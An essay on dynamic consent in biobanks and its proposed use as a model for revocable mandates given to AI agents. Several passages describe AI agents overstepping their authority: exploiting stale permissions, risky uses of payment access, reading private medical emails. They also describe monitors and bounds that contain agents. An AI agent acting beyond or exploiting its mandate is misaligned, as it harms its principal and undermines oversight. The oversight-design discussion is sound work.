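# Dynamic consent as a model for revocable authority given to AI agents

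## What dynamic consent is, and why it is proposed for AI agents

Dynamic consent lets research participants manage their consent through a digital account. A person who gives blood, DNA or health records to a study can log in over the years to see what they agreed to, read how researchers have used the material, and change or withdraw their choices. The approach developed in medical research during the 2000s, mainly around biobanks, which store biological samples and linked health data for research, often for decades.

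Dynamic consent is now relevant to AI because of agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone, such as sending email, buying goods or changing files. People give agents standing permission to act, sometimes for months, and like research participants, they need a way to see what they have allowed and to revoke it. Whether the biobanks' design would work for them is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how well it has worked for research participants.

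### Informed consent and why biobanks strain it

Informed consent requires researchers to explain what a study involves and obtain people's agreement before studying them. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's 1964 statement of ethics for medical research, made this a principle, and later legal instruments adopted it. In *Dynamic consent* (2014), Kaye, Whitley and colleagues base the requirement on respect for persons and individual autonomy. They add that privacy law in most countries also rests on consent, though sometimes with exceptions for medical research. In practice, the participant reads an information sheet and then signs a form. The sheet covers the study's purpose and risks, how long the researchers will keep the data, and who else will receive it.

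That procedure suits a drug trial, which has one treatment and an end date, but it works poorly for a biobank. Many teams use the same samples, often for projects that nobody had thought of when the donor signed, so no information sheet could have described them. Asking every donor to consent to each new project is slow and expensive, and the biobank loses the donors it can no longer find.

The risk is also different. Once the sample has been taken, a donor faces little physical danger, but someone could learn private information from the data. Removing names gives only partial protection. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* (Oliva, Kaphle and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that match a genome to public information such as a family history, and others that determine whether a particular person took part in a study of a rare disease. As these techniques improve, the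 risk can grow after the donor has consented.

Someone also has to check each proposed use of the data against the donors' consent. In public repositories of human genomes, a data access committee does this by hand for every research request, and Oliva and colleagues note that the work does not scale easily.

### Five ways of asking

Ethicists and biobanks have developed several models of consent to deal with this. An invented donor, Maria, illustrates how they differ. She is 40, gives a blood sample to a regional biobank, and lets it link the sample to her hospital records.

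Under study-specific consent, the biobank describes each new project to Maria and releases her sample only if she agrees. She knows what she is agreeing to every time, but she may receive a great many requests over thirty years.

Tiered consent lets a biobank participant choose which uses to allow when she enrols. She might allow research on heart disease and cancer, but not use by commercial companies. The biobank then follows those choices.

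Broad consent is one agreement at the start to a wide range of future research, under stated rules and an oversight body. Maria signs once, and a committee decides whether each later project falls within what she accepted. (Blanket consent, in which she would permit any use at all with no such rules, is less common.)

With meta-consent, Maria chooses how the biobank will ask her for consent in future. She could require a new request whenever a company wants her DNA, and tell the biobank never to ask her about university studies of her hospital records.

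Dynamic consent gives her an account that she can open at any age to see her current choices and what researchers have done under them, and to narrow, widen or withdraw any part of her consent. If a project on psychiatric genetics troubles her, she can refuse it and leave the rest of her consent in place.

These models overlap, because dynamic consent is mainly a channel through which a person gives and revises permission, and that permission can take several forms. Maria could use her account to give broad consent and then ignore the account for a decade. Kaye and colleagues make this point in reply to critics who suppose that dynamic consent obliges donors to answer the same question repeatedly. They present it as a tool for obtaining and acting on consent of any kind, including broad consent. The remaining disagreement with broad consent is about how much weight a biobank should put on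 later revision by the participant, and how much on the judgement of an oversight body.

Without such an account, a biobank often lets Maria choose only between staying in for every approved project and leaving altogether. An account lets her withdraw partially, but the biobank or the researcher decides which options appear on the screen.

### Where the model came from

The idea of dynamic consent predates the term. In 2001 the company First Genetic Trust proposed to act as a broker between researchers and the people whose genetic data they wanted, releasing information only with the person's specific consent. In 2007 an Italian group began using live interaction between researchers and participants.

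Jane Kaye's team at the University of Oxford coined the term "dynamic consent" during EnCoRe (Ensuring Consent and Revocation), a British project that ran from June 2008 to April 2012. Two research councils and the government's Technology Strategy Board funded the project, and its other partners included Hewlett-Packard and the London School of Economics. EnCoRe set out to give people more control over personal data held by organisations of all kinds, not only medical ones, and to make revoking consent as workable as giving it. The team developed dynamic consent in the context of three Oxford biobanks. Their design attached each person's preferences to the data in machine-readable form, so that a laboratory receiving the data would also receive the conditions.

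Kaye and colleagues, who developed the model, described it in detail in a 2014 article. Such systems were still being designed for biobanks, so the article's claims about cheaper recruitment and greater trust were forecasts. The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study had already been using the model since 2011. CHRIS follows the health of people in a province of northern Italy over many years and gives them a consent page with options they can change. It was the first biobank study to adopt dynamic consent, and it provides much of the long-term evidence on how participants use it.

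### What an AI agent's mandate is

An AI agent acts on behalf of a person, called its principal. The continuing authority the principal gives the agent is called its mandate. A mandate has a scope (which accounts and kinds of action it covers), limits such as a spending cap, and a duration.

OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, are a current consumer example. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers on the $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune). A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets it access.

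Dots also keep working after the user closes the app. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a standing assignment to watch an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

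Suppose Maria wants a dot to watch her internet bill. She sets its mandate through several separate choices, some made weeks apart, rather than by signing a single document.

Maria begins by connecting her email account. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, the user signs in to the provider, reviews the services and permissions requested, and authorises them. Online services commonly use an access token for this step, a digital key that lets software act in an account without holding the owner's password. The token carries scopes, which are labels for what it permits. One scope might cover reading a calendar and another writing to it. A second key, the refresh token, can keep the access active long after she has forgotten granting it.

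Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). An ordinary password login has no list of scopes, so an agent that signs in this way can generally reach whatever its principal could reach, unless another control stops it.

Maria must also decide how often the software should consult her. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which covers connected apps in general, lists four settings. "Always ask" requires her approval even for reading. A second setting lets ChatGPT read freely but requires it to ask before changing anything. A third approves low-risk actions automatically, but riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval requests for every action the app supports, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. Actions that may require extra review include sending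 a message, deleting a file, changing security settings and spending money.

Where a setting requires approval, Maria sees a permission prompt, which is a mid-task request for the principal to approve or refuse one action. In ChatGPT, the prompt describes the app and the proposed action, and she can decline or allow it once. In some cases she can also choose "Always allow", which turns her answer about one email into a permission for later ones. A mandate can therefore widen in the middle of a task, while Maria is thinking about the email in front of her. OpenAI doesn't offer this option for actions that need additional safety review. Purchases by dots have a separate approval step, which subscribers in the United States complete through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

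Two other kinds of control need less of her attention. A standing rule is an instruction, set in advance, that allows a whole class of actions, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask her first. An example is "never send anything to my employer". In automated review, software, usually another model, approves or blocks each action. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists both Custom Rules, through which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

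The controls for revoking authority are as scattered as those for granting it. Maria can pause her dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. But for connected apps, a stricter permission setting affects only when ChatGPT must ask for permission. The app stays connected and the provider's grant stays in force. To end future access, she has to disconnect the account, and the provider may also have its own unlinking control.

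### The problem the two cases share

When Maria gave permission to the biobank and to her dot, nobody had yet planned the studies or steps she was authorising. In both cases, the party receiving the permission would work out the specifics later.

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. The paper is a working draft by staff at China Mobile, Huawei and the Chinese internet registry CNNIC, addressed to the group that maintains OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for access tokens. In the example, a user tells her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant reads her calendar, checks the weather and searches for parks. On Tuesday afternoon, once a park has been chosen, it needs two permissions it did not have at the start: one to book the site and one to write to the calendar.

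OAuth assumes that the user is present and approves a fixed list of scopes at the start. In the picnic case, the request arrives a day late and shows the names of the scopes but not Monday's instruction. The user may want to know which park it is or whether there is a fee, but the standard screen only lets her grant or deny. If she changes her mind about the picnic, no standard command cancels every permission attached to that task while leaving the assistant's other work alone. Individual companies can build such features, but the problem, according to the draft, is that they have no common method for doing so.

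The resemblance between donor and principal has limits. A biobank uses something Maria gave it, whereas an agent acts in her name, and the people who receive its emails treat them as coming from her. Research proposals also go through a committee over weeks or months, while an agent may complete a long chain of steps in an afternoon with nobody watching. Letting Maria revise her choices once a year might be adequate for the biobank but of little use for the agent.

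There are three competing positions on how to handle open-ended permission. Supporters of revisable consent would give Maria an account where she can see what happens under her authority and change it at any time. A second group prefers broad permission under strong oversight. Maria would agree once, in general terms, and then an ethics or access committee (for the biobank) or automated review (for the agent) would check each use. A third group favours rules set in advance about when to ask her. In research, this approach is called meta-consent, and standing rules serve a similar purpose for agents.

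Four disputed questions bear on the choice among them. The first is whether people revise their permissions when they can. If hardly anyone does, the account may protect few people in practice, although a participant can value an exit that she never uses. The second is whether repeated requests lead people to exercise judgement. They may instead cause consent fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from being asked too often, and an approval is then very weak evidence of what the person wanted. The third is whether withdrawal takes effect, since a laboratory abroad may already hold Maria's data, and her dot may already have sent the email. The fourth is whether people can still withdraw once they rely on an agent. Leaving a biobank barely changes Maria's daily life. But after a dot has handled her bills, her calendar and half her correspondence for a year, she might have no practical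 way of managing without it, even though she could still press the button that disconnects it.

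## The case for consent that can be revised at any time

Supporters of revisable consent start from the fact that a biobank donor signs once, but the research may run for thirty years while her health, family and opinions change. Kaye and colleagues argue that people exercise autonomy through decisions they make throughout their lives, so one signature cannot settle the question permanently. They take respect for persons to mean giving people as much control over their information and samples as is reasonably achievable. They find the same idea in a 2009 English appeal judgment, in which Lord Justice Laws wrote that autonomy should make a person master of the facts about his own identity, including his health.

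Much depends on what counts as "reasonably achievable". When asking donors again meant posting thousands of letters, a biobank could fairly say that one signature was the best it could do. A website makes asking cheaper, so on this view the biobank owes its donors more. But a biobank can also argue that a platform costs too much to be reasonably achievable. Goncharov, Suominen and Cook (2022) favour the model in *Dynamic consent and personalised medicine*, but concede that it is out of reach for projects without significant funding to develop it.

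The team behind CHRIS, the South Tyrol study, relies more on trust. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes how participants agree to something broad at the start and learn what it involves as the research proceeds. The researchers keep reporting what they are doing, and participants can change their choices in response. The team also had a practical motive, since it expected people who trusted the study and heard from it regularly to come back for follow-up visits.

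Revisable choices may also keep people in a study that they would otherwise leave. If Maria, the invented donor, no longer wants outside databases to hold her genetic data, she can stop the sharing and let the biobank's own researchers keep using it. If she could only accept every use or withdraw, the biobank might lose her data altogether. Mascalzoni and colleagues think some people might have dropped out of CHRIS, or never joined, without such an option. Kaye and colleagues had made a similar prediction in 2014.

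Italian law gave the CHRIS team a further reason, because the country's 2003 privacy code required specific consent, and renewed consent for new studies, and the team judged that going back to everyone each time would cost too much. Broad consent can also put a biobank at risk when the rules change. *Dynamic Consent: a potential solution to some of the challenges of modern biomedical research* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of LifeGene, a Swedish population biobank that had already recruited many people when the national data inspectorate temporarily suspended its work. The inspectorate thought LifeGene's broad consent was too vague to satisfy forthcoming regulation. A biobank with a working channel to its donors could at least have asked them for consent again.

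Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues based their conclusions on a two-day workshop in Oxford in October 2015, where researchers, lawyers, ethicists and research participants compared their experience of dynamic consent platforms. Their claims that dynamic consent helps recruitment and retention therefore rest mainly on the judgement of people who had worked with it, several of whom had designed the platforms discussed.

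### How a platform works

The biobank needs to know who is using an account, because a stranger who got into Maria's could read her medical results or change what researchers may do with her samples. CHRIS participants log in to their personal area, MyCHRIS, with a username and password. *The dynamic consent of the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS)* (Biasiotto, Pramstaller and Mascalzoni, 2021) explains that actions with consequences, including changing a consent choice, joining a new sub-study and downloading clinical records, also require a one-time code sent by email or text message. Changes made this way have legal force.

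Participants then receive information, usually in layers, so that they can read as much detail as they want. CTRL (for "control"), a platform that the research network Australian Genomics built for its patients, puts each point in a short statement with an expandable section underneath. Haas, Teare and colleagues (2021), in *‘CTRL’*, adopted this format after interviewees complained about long forms that patients do not read. CHRIS sends a brochure to people's homes and shows them a nine-minute film at the study centre. The film cut the time staff spent explaining the study from about 20 minutes to less than five, according to Pattaro, Gögele and colleagues (2015), in *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study*. Staff also thought that participants understood more, because they asked fewer and more specific questions, but this impression is not a test of understanding.

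The Harvard Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers agree to make their genomes public, requires them to pass an online exam before they can consent. Such tests seem to be unusual. Goncharov and colleagues cite a review which found that five systems did too little to check people's understanding before accepting their consent.

The participant makes her choices one at a time instead of signing once for everything. She might allow university researchers to use her data but refuse companies, or ask to hear about only some kinds of genetic result. Each answer goes into a record that also keeps her earlier answers. CTRL passes changes to the study's main database, where staff can look up a patient's current preferences and all earlier ones. If anyone later asked whether the biobank was entitled to release Maria's sample in a particular month, it could check what she allowed at the time. ATHENA,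 a platform in the Australian state of Queensland, gives people a digital receipt and emails them a copy of what they signed. Nobody, including administrators, can edit a consent response in ATHENA.

Participants' choices have an effect only if they reach the people handling the material. CHRIS links these choices to the code that identifies each participant's data, so the database can automatically leave out people who refused a given use. The more ambitious EnCoRe design would cryptographically wrap preferences and data together before they left the biobank, so that the preferences travel with the data. Kaye and colleagues proposed combining this with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. An outside laboratory could then obtain results without decrypting anyone's identifiable records.

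Participants also need to know how their data is being used, since otherwise they have little reason to revise their consent. MyCHRIS shows them which projects are using it, and newsletters and the study's website report on findings. When a project goes beyond what people have accepted, researchers can use the platform to request new consent. Participants can often choose how they receive these messages. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues see this choice as a way to avoid overwhelming people, though it may not prevent consent fatigue.

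Participants can turn off individual permissions or leave the study entirely. Pattaro and colleagues listed three options for people who wanted to leave CHRIS. The study could delete their data and destroy their samples, keep using their data without contacting them again, or limit use to studies already under way.

Published descriptions differ on how participants can leave the study. Pattaro and colleagues say they can do it online or through the study centre, whereas Mascalzoni and colleagues mention only contacting the centre. A phone call gives staff a chance to explain the options, but it takes more effort than changing a setting.

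### The twelve questions in CHRIS

CHRIS invited every adult in the middle and upper part of Val Venosta, an Alpine valley in northern Italy, and recruited 13,393 of them between 2011 and 2018. Each person learned about the study at the study centre, from an assistant or, after roughly the first six months, from the film. They then completed a consent form on a screen with an assistant nearby. The form had twelve questions, one of them in two parts.

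| Question | Answer | Can the participant change it later? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Taking part in the visit and its tests | Must be yes | No |
| 2. Processing of data and samples | Must be yes | Only by withdrawing |
| 3. Storage of data | Must be yes | Only by withdrawing |
| 4a. Sharing with defined research partners | Yes or no | Yes |
| 4b. Sharing through research databases | Yes or no | Yes |
| 5. Delivery of medical reports | At the centre or at home | No |
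| 6. Awareness that researchers will draw up family trees | Must be yes | No |
| 7. Contact after the visit | Yes or no | Yes |
| 8. Awareness that there is no economic benefit | Must be yes | No |
| 9. Storage of samples in the biobank | Must be yes | Only by withdrawing |
| 10. Data and samples after death or incapacity | Destroy, anonymise or keep using | Yes |
| 11. Awareness of the research purpose | Must be yes | No |
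| 12. Individual research results | All, none, only those that matter for one's own health and allow action, or only those that may matter for relatives | Yes |

Eight questions are compulsory. If someone answers no to a point the study requires, the assistant explains why it is necessary, and anyone who still refuses cannot join. Mascalzoni and colleagues say the questions also check understanding, which explains why three of them only record that the person is aware of a fact.

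Participants can revise only their answers to the other four questions, which cover who outside the study receives their data, whether the study may contact them, what happens after death or incapacity, and which results they receive. None of these questions concerns the subject of the research. Pattaro and colleagues name psychiatric health as one of the study's areas, but if Maria objected to psychiatric genetics, she could not exclude it on this form. She could stop all her data from being shared outside the study, or withdraw. In this respect, a tiered consent form, which lets people select diseases when they enrol, would give her more choice than CHRIS does.

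The CHRIS team describes its consent as broad about the aims of research and specific about the rules for using data. An outside group that wants the data must apply to an access committee of experts from several disciplines. The committee considers whether the project is scientifically sound, fits the aims of CHRIS and complies with its ethical and legal rules. An ethics board must also approve the project. The group then signs a contract and receives only coded data, and it needs the access committee's approval again before it publishes results. A separate committee, which includes some of the participants, reviews major changes to the study.

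The ethics board also decides how the study will approach participants about each approved project. If the original information described the project well enough, participants hear about it through MyCHRIS and the newsletter without being asked to consent again. If the description lacked detail, they receive a specific notice and are included unless they opt out. A project that nobody foresaw needs their active agreement, and one that collects new samples or data for a different purpose needs a new consent form. The board's decision therefore determines whether a participant who ignores her messages is included in a project.

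Critics have worried that dynamic consent would weaken oversight by moving decisions to participants. Biasiotto and colleagues answer that experts in CHRIS keep their authority over scientific value and ethical standards. This answer is convincing, but it restricts how much control the team can claim participants have. Participants set some limits, and committees decide nearly everything within them. In practice, CHRIS looks much like broad consent with a few adjustable settings and regular information for participants.

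The design has made it easier to change the study. When follow-up visits began in 2019, the team added questions about access to medical records and about growing long-lived cell lines from participants' samples. It also asked participants for their views on the question about genetic results, then rewrote it. The new version used four diseases as examples of the news they might receive, including Huntington's disease, which has no cure, and breast cancer, for which prevention is possible. During the pandemic, the team contacted more than four thousand people in a short time about a COVID-19 study and collected consent entirely online.

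About 79% of South Tyroleans used the internet in 2018, and older people were the least familiar with it. CHRIS therefore lets participants decline the MyCHRIS website and make changes by signed letter, with a copy of an identity document.

The study lost little data because of the choices people made when they enrolled. Among participants who agreed to storage, 99.7% allowed sharing with research partners and 98.6% allowed sharing through databases. People were more cautious about what should happen if they died or lost capacity. About 86% let the research continue, 9% asked for anonymisation and 5% wanted everything destroyed. So roughly one person in seven set a limit that a yes-or-no consent form would not have offered. Very few participants later changed any answer.

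### CTRL and ATHENA

CTRL serves patients in a study that planned to recruit up to 5,000 people for genomic testing, through 18 projects on rare diseases and cancer. Patients still sign a paper form at their appointment that includes broad consent to future research, and those who want an account open one afterwards. Haas and colleagues originally intended recruiters and patients to go through the online version together. But clinics lacked tablets and computers, and recruiters did not want to lengthen an already long appointment. Registration also required a study number, and research rules barred staff from issuing one before the patient had consented.

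When a patient first logs in to CTRL, she watches a three-minute animation about dynamic consent. She then answers four sets of questions, on the genomic test, the research, the results she wants back, and future sharing of her samples and data. In the last two sets she can answer "not sure", which counts as no until she changes it. Answering "not sure" therefore restricts what researchers may do, but a patient who never opens an account remains under the broad paper consent.

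The questions on sharing follow the Data Use Ontology, a standard set of computer-readable codes for who may use a dataset and for what purpose. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, developed the codes. They can describe permissions for a whole dataset, but CTRL applies them to each person separately. In principle, a database in another country could then apply Maria's conditions without anyone there interpreting an Australian consent form.

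The team originally planned to let patients decide which kinds of research each type of organisation could do, but it thought the resulting grid was too complicated and a poor fit with the standard. Patients now approve organisations in one list and research purposes in another, so they cannot specify that universities may study anything while companies may study only cancer. Even with the simpler lists, Haas and colleagues were unsure whether each shared dataset would include enough people to be useful once everyone's restrictions were applied.

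ATHENA has a different purpose. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (Xiong, Bonner and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to enrol more than a million people as they attend Queensland's health services. Each person would consent to the state health department using their medical records for research, including those held by hospitals and family doctors, and to researchers contacting them again. Staff would search the records for people who suit a new trial and invite them through the platform. Anyone interested would then sign on screen to release their contact details to the trial team.

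ATHENA's account serves mainly to bring people new research, although they can also use it to withdraw. The permission to use their records covers future studies that nobody has yet specified, so the programme still depends on broad consent for its most sensitive material.

Its developers began with 13 interviews. Several interviewees said they had never been told the results of trials they had taken part in, and many wanted to know how researchers had used their data. Health staff at a later workshop proposed a page listing the papers each person's data had contributed to. The tested version had neither this page nor a link to death records, which would have stopped messages going to people who had died. The developers left some planned features out of this version because of time and cost.

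### Approval and measured effects

Participants usually like the idea of control when researchers ask about it. CHRIS surveyed a group of participants during their visits between July and October 2014. CHRIS Portal's *Dynamic consent survey (CHRIS baseline)* includes the statement "Being able to change the consent granted gives me peace of mind." Mascalzoni and colleagues report that respondents valued this ability and strongly endorsed the study. However, respondents had already chosen to attend, and six of the seven statements were favourable, so agreeing was easy. Peace of mind is still a real benefit, even for someone who never changes a setting.

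Fewer people answered the ATHENA team's survey. Of the 17 who did, 12 agreed that they liked being able to make consent choices, four were neutral and one disagreed. All of them had already agreed to hear about a study, received the link and logged in, so the survey missed anyone the platform had put off earlier.

People express more doubt in open conversation. In *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research*, Teare, Prictor and Kaye (2020) recall focus groups from 2013 with donors to three biobanks. Many donors barely remembered giving consent. They liked the idea of being able to review it but could not necessarily imagine changing their minds. They were most attracted by news of the research and a way to talk to the researchers. Teare and colleagues, leading advocates of the model, accept that control may appeal more as an idea than in practice.

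Participants in EXCEED, a long-running health study that had used broad consent, were even less enthusiastic. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* reports that they did not want a dynamic consent interface, although the researchers had expected them to. The participants were positive about the concept and suggested features, but they trusted the study and were content with the consent they had given. The researchers wondered whether adding an interface might put that trust at risk. The finding counts against the argument from trust, because these participants had come to trust EXCEED without any such account.

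Dynamic consent may not be the only model that offers what people value. *Dynamic consent, communication and return of results in large-scale health data reuse* cites earlier research which found that people wanted to know about the sharing of health data and be able to opt out, but also wanted a review process to oversee it. Broad consent can also include a review process, as well as a newsletter to keep people informed.

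*A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* (Lay, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025) covers the experience of participants and researchers published up to May 2023. Only 12 of the 1,611 papers screened from five databases qualified, and they yielded 31 benefits and eight challenges. The benefits included easier management of consent, greater trust and engagement, and lower costs. The main challenges were consent fatigue and the exclusion of people who lack digital access or skills.

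The score of 31 to eight is weak evidence of whether the model works. Each item is a theme that the reviewers found in the papers, so a minor convenience counts as much as a serious obstacle. Most of the 12 papers were qualitative, so a benefit could be listed because people had described it, even if no one had measured its size. Lay and colleagues conclude that dynamic consent is valuable and its challenges surmountable, but they also call for research to measure its effect on recruitment and retention, and to find out whether people want to change their consent and do so.

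CHRIS set out to recruit at least 10,000 people and exceeded that target by a third. In two of its sub-studies, 77% and 86% of those invited took part. But besides using dynamic consent, the team held village meetings, worked with family doctors, hired staff who spoke the local dialect and sent everyone their clinical results. Any of these could have raised participation, and there was no similar valley with ordinary consent for comparison. Mascalzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally assess outcomes.

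The evidence on whether dynamic consent improves inclusion is mixed. Goncharov and colleagues credit it with helping under-represented groups to take part, and cite All of Us, an American research programme in which more than 80% of participants came from such groups. That figure covers the whole recruitment effort, of which the online platform was only one part. By contrast, Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues cite experience in which people who enrolled electronically were less diverse in ethnicity and education than those who enrolled by other means.

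The most relevant evidence on keeping doubters in a study comes from an Australian project that screened couples for genetic conditions they might pass on to their children. It recruited them through a platform built on CTRL. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* reports that 82% of all participants agreed to share their data for health and medical research. Among those who had contacted the project with questions about data, or whose partner had, only 32% agreed. So people with concerns about data took part even though most of them refused this kind of sharing. If a single form had made sharing a condition of screening, they might have stayed out of the study or signed anyway.

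Goncharov and colleagues suggested testing dynamic consent in randomised trials, with some recruits receiving paper consent and others a dynamic consent account. Four years later, *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (2026) still describes the evidence that dynamic consent works in real use as relatively limited, and its effect on people's engagement and decisions as mixed.

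## The case for giving AI agents the same kind of mandate

The evidence from health studies is thin, but several groups working on AI agents have proposed similar controls for their own reasons. They want a principal to be able to grant an agent authority for particular tasks and a limited time, see how the agent used it, and revoke all or part of it.

### Who asks for revocable authority, and why

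Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, give the fullest list of conditions for such a mandate. They argue that someone who may do something by hand in her online account should also be free to have software do it for her, even if the platform objects, provided that the agent meets a safety standard and she has authorised it explicitly. Explicit authorisation means she knows which agent she is authorising, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, and which actions need separate confirmation. It should also be specific to a task, so permission to compare products does not extend to paying for them. When she revokes it, the agent's credentials should stop working and its pending tasks should halt, while her own account stays open.

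Zhang and Xu think a user who cannot end the arrangement has come close to handing over the account. Much of their paper is an economic model of how users, agent companies and platforms invest under different rules, but they include revocability in their definition of the right rather than deriving it from the model.

Engineers ask for similar controls because they cannot predict what an agent will do. Slides from a 2026 workshop at the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, say that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they fall due. It needs permission to move money, but the same permission would let it invest the money in something risky. Their report is an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation,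 which develops digital identity standards.

Bucci and colleagues also describe "authority creep", in which a cautious user starts by granting an agent few permissions and considers each request for more. She nearly always agrees, then stops reading the requests, and finally grants broad access to end the interruptions.

They separate delegation from impersonation with the example of a nightclub that admits people by personal code. If Maria lends a friend her code, she cannot shut him out again without changing her own code, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. An agent that signs in with her password creates the same two problems. Under true delegation, the agent has its own permission, which Maria can revoke without changing her password and which the records identify as the agent's.

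*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital token for delegating authority to an AI agent. The user signs the token, which identifies both her and the agent and can limit what the agent may do. It should also carry conditions such as an expiry date or an address where a shop can check whether she has revoked it. For a flight purchase, the paper recommends that the booking service hold the card and enforce a spending limit. Giving the agent the card number and asking it to keep to a budget would rely on the agent to obey.

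Authority that a user properly granted can still be exploited after the circumstances behind it have changed, as *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) showed in tests on three agent systems. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* therefore requires systems to check authority when the agent acts. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes writing conditions into the grant itself. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent works inside the company's network.

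Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that how long an agent's permissions last should depend on the stakes. They accept standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. In fields such as health care, access would last only as long as the task and might need a person's approval. Their system would also cancel permissions automatically if the agent's reputation score suddenly dropped or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour. This safeguard would work while Maria was asleep, but it responds to the agent's misbehaviour, whereas dynamic consent also lets people withdraw because they have changed their minds.

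Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, come closest to the reasoning behind dynamic consent. They report on three days of discussion among 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. They argue that consent cannot be a single event when one request sets off many steps involving several companies, and when the same permission may matter more or less a day later. They also reject asking for consent at every step, because cookie banners have taught people to click out of habit. These are experts' judgements about the problems, and the workshop did not test any remedy.

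Some of what these groups want already exists. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users keep controlling permissions they had already granted, but few of the research systems let users edit or revoke them.

Work on AI that invokes dynamic consent by name usually concerns data. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate data to civic AI projects, gave participants a dashboard for setting how developers could use their data. It cites the view that dynamic consent matters especially for AI because developers may reuse the same data in several rounds of training. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) calls for "more dynamic models of consent", again for personal data and the content that AI systems generate from it.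 The proposals about agents' authority draw instead on computer security, economics and contract law. Treating an agent's mandate like a biobank participant's consent goes beyond both sets of proposals.

### A mandate for one household

Suppose Maria wants an agent to handle email, the calendar and shopping for herself, her husband Luca and their daughter. Its mandate, based on the CHRIS consent form, might have these twelve terms.

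| Term | Setting on 1 March | Can Maria change it later? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Messages disclose that software wrote them for Maria | Must be yes | No |
| 2. A log records every action, and the agent cannot edit it | Must be yes | No |
| 3. Only Maria can widen the mandate | Must be yes | No |
| 4. Changing passwords, deleting mail permanently, signing contracts | Forbidden | Only by making a new mandate |
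| 5. Email | Read and draft; send only to the school and the dentist | Yes |
| 6. Calendar | Read and write the family calendar; no access to Maria's work calendar | Yes |
| 7. Purchases | Household goods from three named shops | Yes |
| 8. Spending | €60 an order and €200 a month | Yes, up to a ceiling of €300 a month |
| 9. Passing tasks to other agents | No | Yes |
| 10. Events that suspend a permission until Maria answers a question | A new tool, a different model or provider, a new shop | Yes |
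| 11. Expiry | 31 May | She can bring it forward; renewal needs a new decision |
| 12. Unfinished tasks if she withdraws | Hand them back, finish them, or stop and delete the data | Yes |

Maria can pause the agent, withdraw one permission or end the whole mandate from a page the agent does not run. Term 12 adapts the choice CHRIS gives people who leave. The expiry date ends any permission she has forgotten. An expiry date also lets a system stop tracking a revoked permission once it would have expired anyway, as Bucci and colleagues point out.

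The mandate gives Maria more control than CHRIS gives its participants, because she can change which tasks the agent does, whereas they cannot choose the subject of the research. The mandate's fixed terms also have a different purpose, which is to protect Maria and the people who deal with her agent. An agent could work well without a log, but several of the compulsory answers in CHRIS exist because the study could not run without them.

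The ceiling in term 8 comes from Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*. Let B be the set of everything a grant could ever allow, and P the set of things the agent may do at present. When the software proposes a new set of permissions, a monitor outside the agent applies the rule

P = P(proposed) ∩ B

and so keeps only those proposed permissions that also lie in B. After some weeks of correct orders, the software might propose raising Maria's monthly limit from €200 to €250, and the monitor could accept. If it proposed €400, the agent would get at most €300. Good performance can activate authority that Maria has already granted, but only she can replace B.

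Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent cannot exceed the authority the user has granted if four conditions hold. The monitor must check every consequential action, must not underestimate its effects, and must be outside the agent's control. Helper agents must have no more authority than the agent that calls on them. The proof does not show that the user wants every action within B.

Each grant also lists the changes after which it remains in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent has stayed within B. Term 10 does this in Maria's mandate.

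In the first week of March, the agent orders groceries for €48, accepts a dentist's appointment and answers the school. On 6 March, Maria looks through the log and finds that the agent opened three emails from her sister about a medical diagnosis while searching for a date. The mandate allowed this because she had given access to the whole mailbox. She now excludes her sister's messages. The account also keeps the old version of the mandate, as the Australian platform CTRL does. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes similar records, which nobody can overwrite, for the terms on which one agent uses another.

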